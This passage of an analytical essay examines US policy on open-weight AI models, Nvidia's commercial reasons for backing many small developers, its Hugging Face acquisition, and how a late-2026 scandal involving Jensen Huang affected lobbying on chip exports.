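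Officials considered restrictions because of rivalry with China, and the signatories used the same rivalry to argue for American open models. Measures since July have limited Chinese models in government and supported American ones elsewhere. Business use better explains why private companies can still choose a Chinese model, while rivalry explains the restrictions that do exist. The letter probably mattered less than business use or rivalry, although it let many of the affected companies speak together.

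Pressure from Congress can also work without a ban. Cursor told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August, develops its own Grok models, so Cursor had another reason to switch. Most small modifiers will never get a letter from a congressional committee, but they could lose access to Chinese models in other ways. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

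### Why a chip seller wants many small builders

Nvidia benefits when models are cheap, because people need chips to run them. Suppose a task costs a company $1 on a closed model, including 30 cents for computing, and 10 cents on an open model, nearly all of it for computing. Switching to the open model cuts spending on computing per task by two-thirds, so Nvidia gains only if customers run more than three times as many tasks. Huang evidently expects such growth, since he told Axios that wider use of capable models raises demand for Nvidia's chips. He said this was true of both open and closed models, so Nvidia doesn't need open models to beat closed ones.

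Nvidia also benefits from having many customers. If five companies each buy $40 billion of chips a year from one chip maker, any of them can ask for a discount and threaten to leave. Google and Amazon already design their own chips. If 10,000 customers each buy $20 million's worth instead, none of them has that power. Most small developers rent chips rather than buy them, so Nvidia gains the most when they rent from smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, all of which signed the letter.

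Nvidia's conduct mostly fits this explanation. It releases its own open-weight models, and Huang went to Washington the week after the letter to meet Warner and other lawmakers. In September the company confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia confirms it is buying Hugging Face for $12.93bn and promises to leave it open* (2026). Millions of people choose models on Hugging Face, and after the purchase more of them may run those models on Nvidia's chips.

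The purchase could also change who speaks for small developers. Hugging Face helped write the 2023 proposals on the EU's AI Act and the 2026 objections to California's labelling law. Under Nvidia's ownership, it would have more money for such work but would be unlikely to oppose Nvidia. Nvidia would have its own reason to resist duties on hosts, such as California's rule against knowingly offering image generators that don't add labels. It might fight that rule or comply by blocking hobbyists' uploads, which would cost it almost nothing.

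Fortune (2026) says Nvidia and Microsoft led the letter, and Willison says Microsoft "shepherded" it. A letter costs so little that it hardly needs the kind of rich sponsor Olson described. Huang mainly contributed attention and access, which small developers find harder to get than signatures.

Nvidia's lobbying for its own chip sales was more sustained. Huang spent months lobbying the Trump administration to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, and the administration agreed in December 2025. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China.

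### The November crisis

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting chips to China. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that one of its former executives was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Huang. China denies the allegation. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump pressed its directors. Huang told the Senate that he hadn't believed she was a spy and had never given her confidential information.

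Nvidia evidently kept its influence with the president, but his intervention made matters worse for the company in Congress. Members of both parties tried to attach chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, and the Republican Speaker and the leader of the House Democrats supported adding chip restrictions. One bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the best chips or renting them abroad. Another, the Chip Security Act, concerns location checks. Nvidia also began to look for Democratic lobbyists, because Democrats will control both houses from January and have promised to investigate the company.

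The hearings in early December went badly for Nvidia. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) quotes Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accusing Huang of "willful blindness". John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, said the testimony had seriously damaged Nvidia's credibility. Moolenaar had also led the investigation of Chinese open-weight models, so he has a say on both Nvidia and open models, and he now distrusts the best-known defender of open models.

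Huang kept defending open-weight models. His written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), lists their importance among his three principles for American leadership, then turns to new measures against smuggling and an apology for his affairs. The senators had come to talk about smuggling. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said the race with China was not "some esoteric debate about open or closed systems", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

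Small developers had no part in the scandal, and they couldn't limit its effects or stop Nvidia from linking their cause to its sales in China. The damage to open models seems modest so far, because Microsoft, Google and hundreds of other signatories can make the same argument without Huang. The House committees had also recommended public support for American open models during the crisis, three days before Huang returned.

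Small developers' interests in the chip-export bills differ from Nvidia's. Nvidia would lose sales under a permanent ban. If fewer chips went to China, an American start-up might find them cheaper to rent, but the next versions of Chinese models such as Qwen and Kimi might be weaker or arrive later. Which effect matters more depends on whether the start-up trains its own models or modifies Chinese ones, so small developers have no common position for Nvidia to represent.
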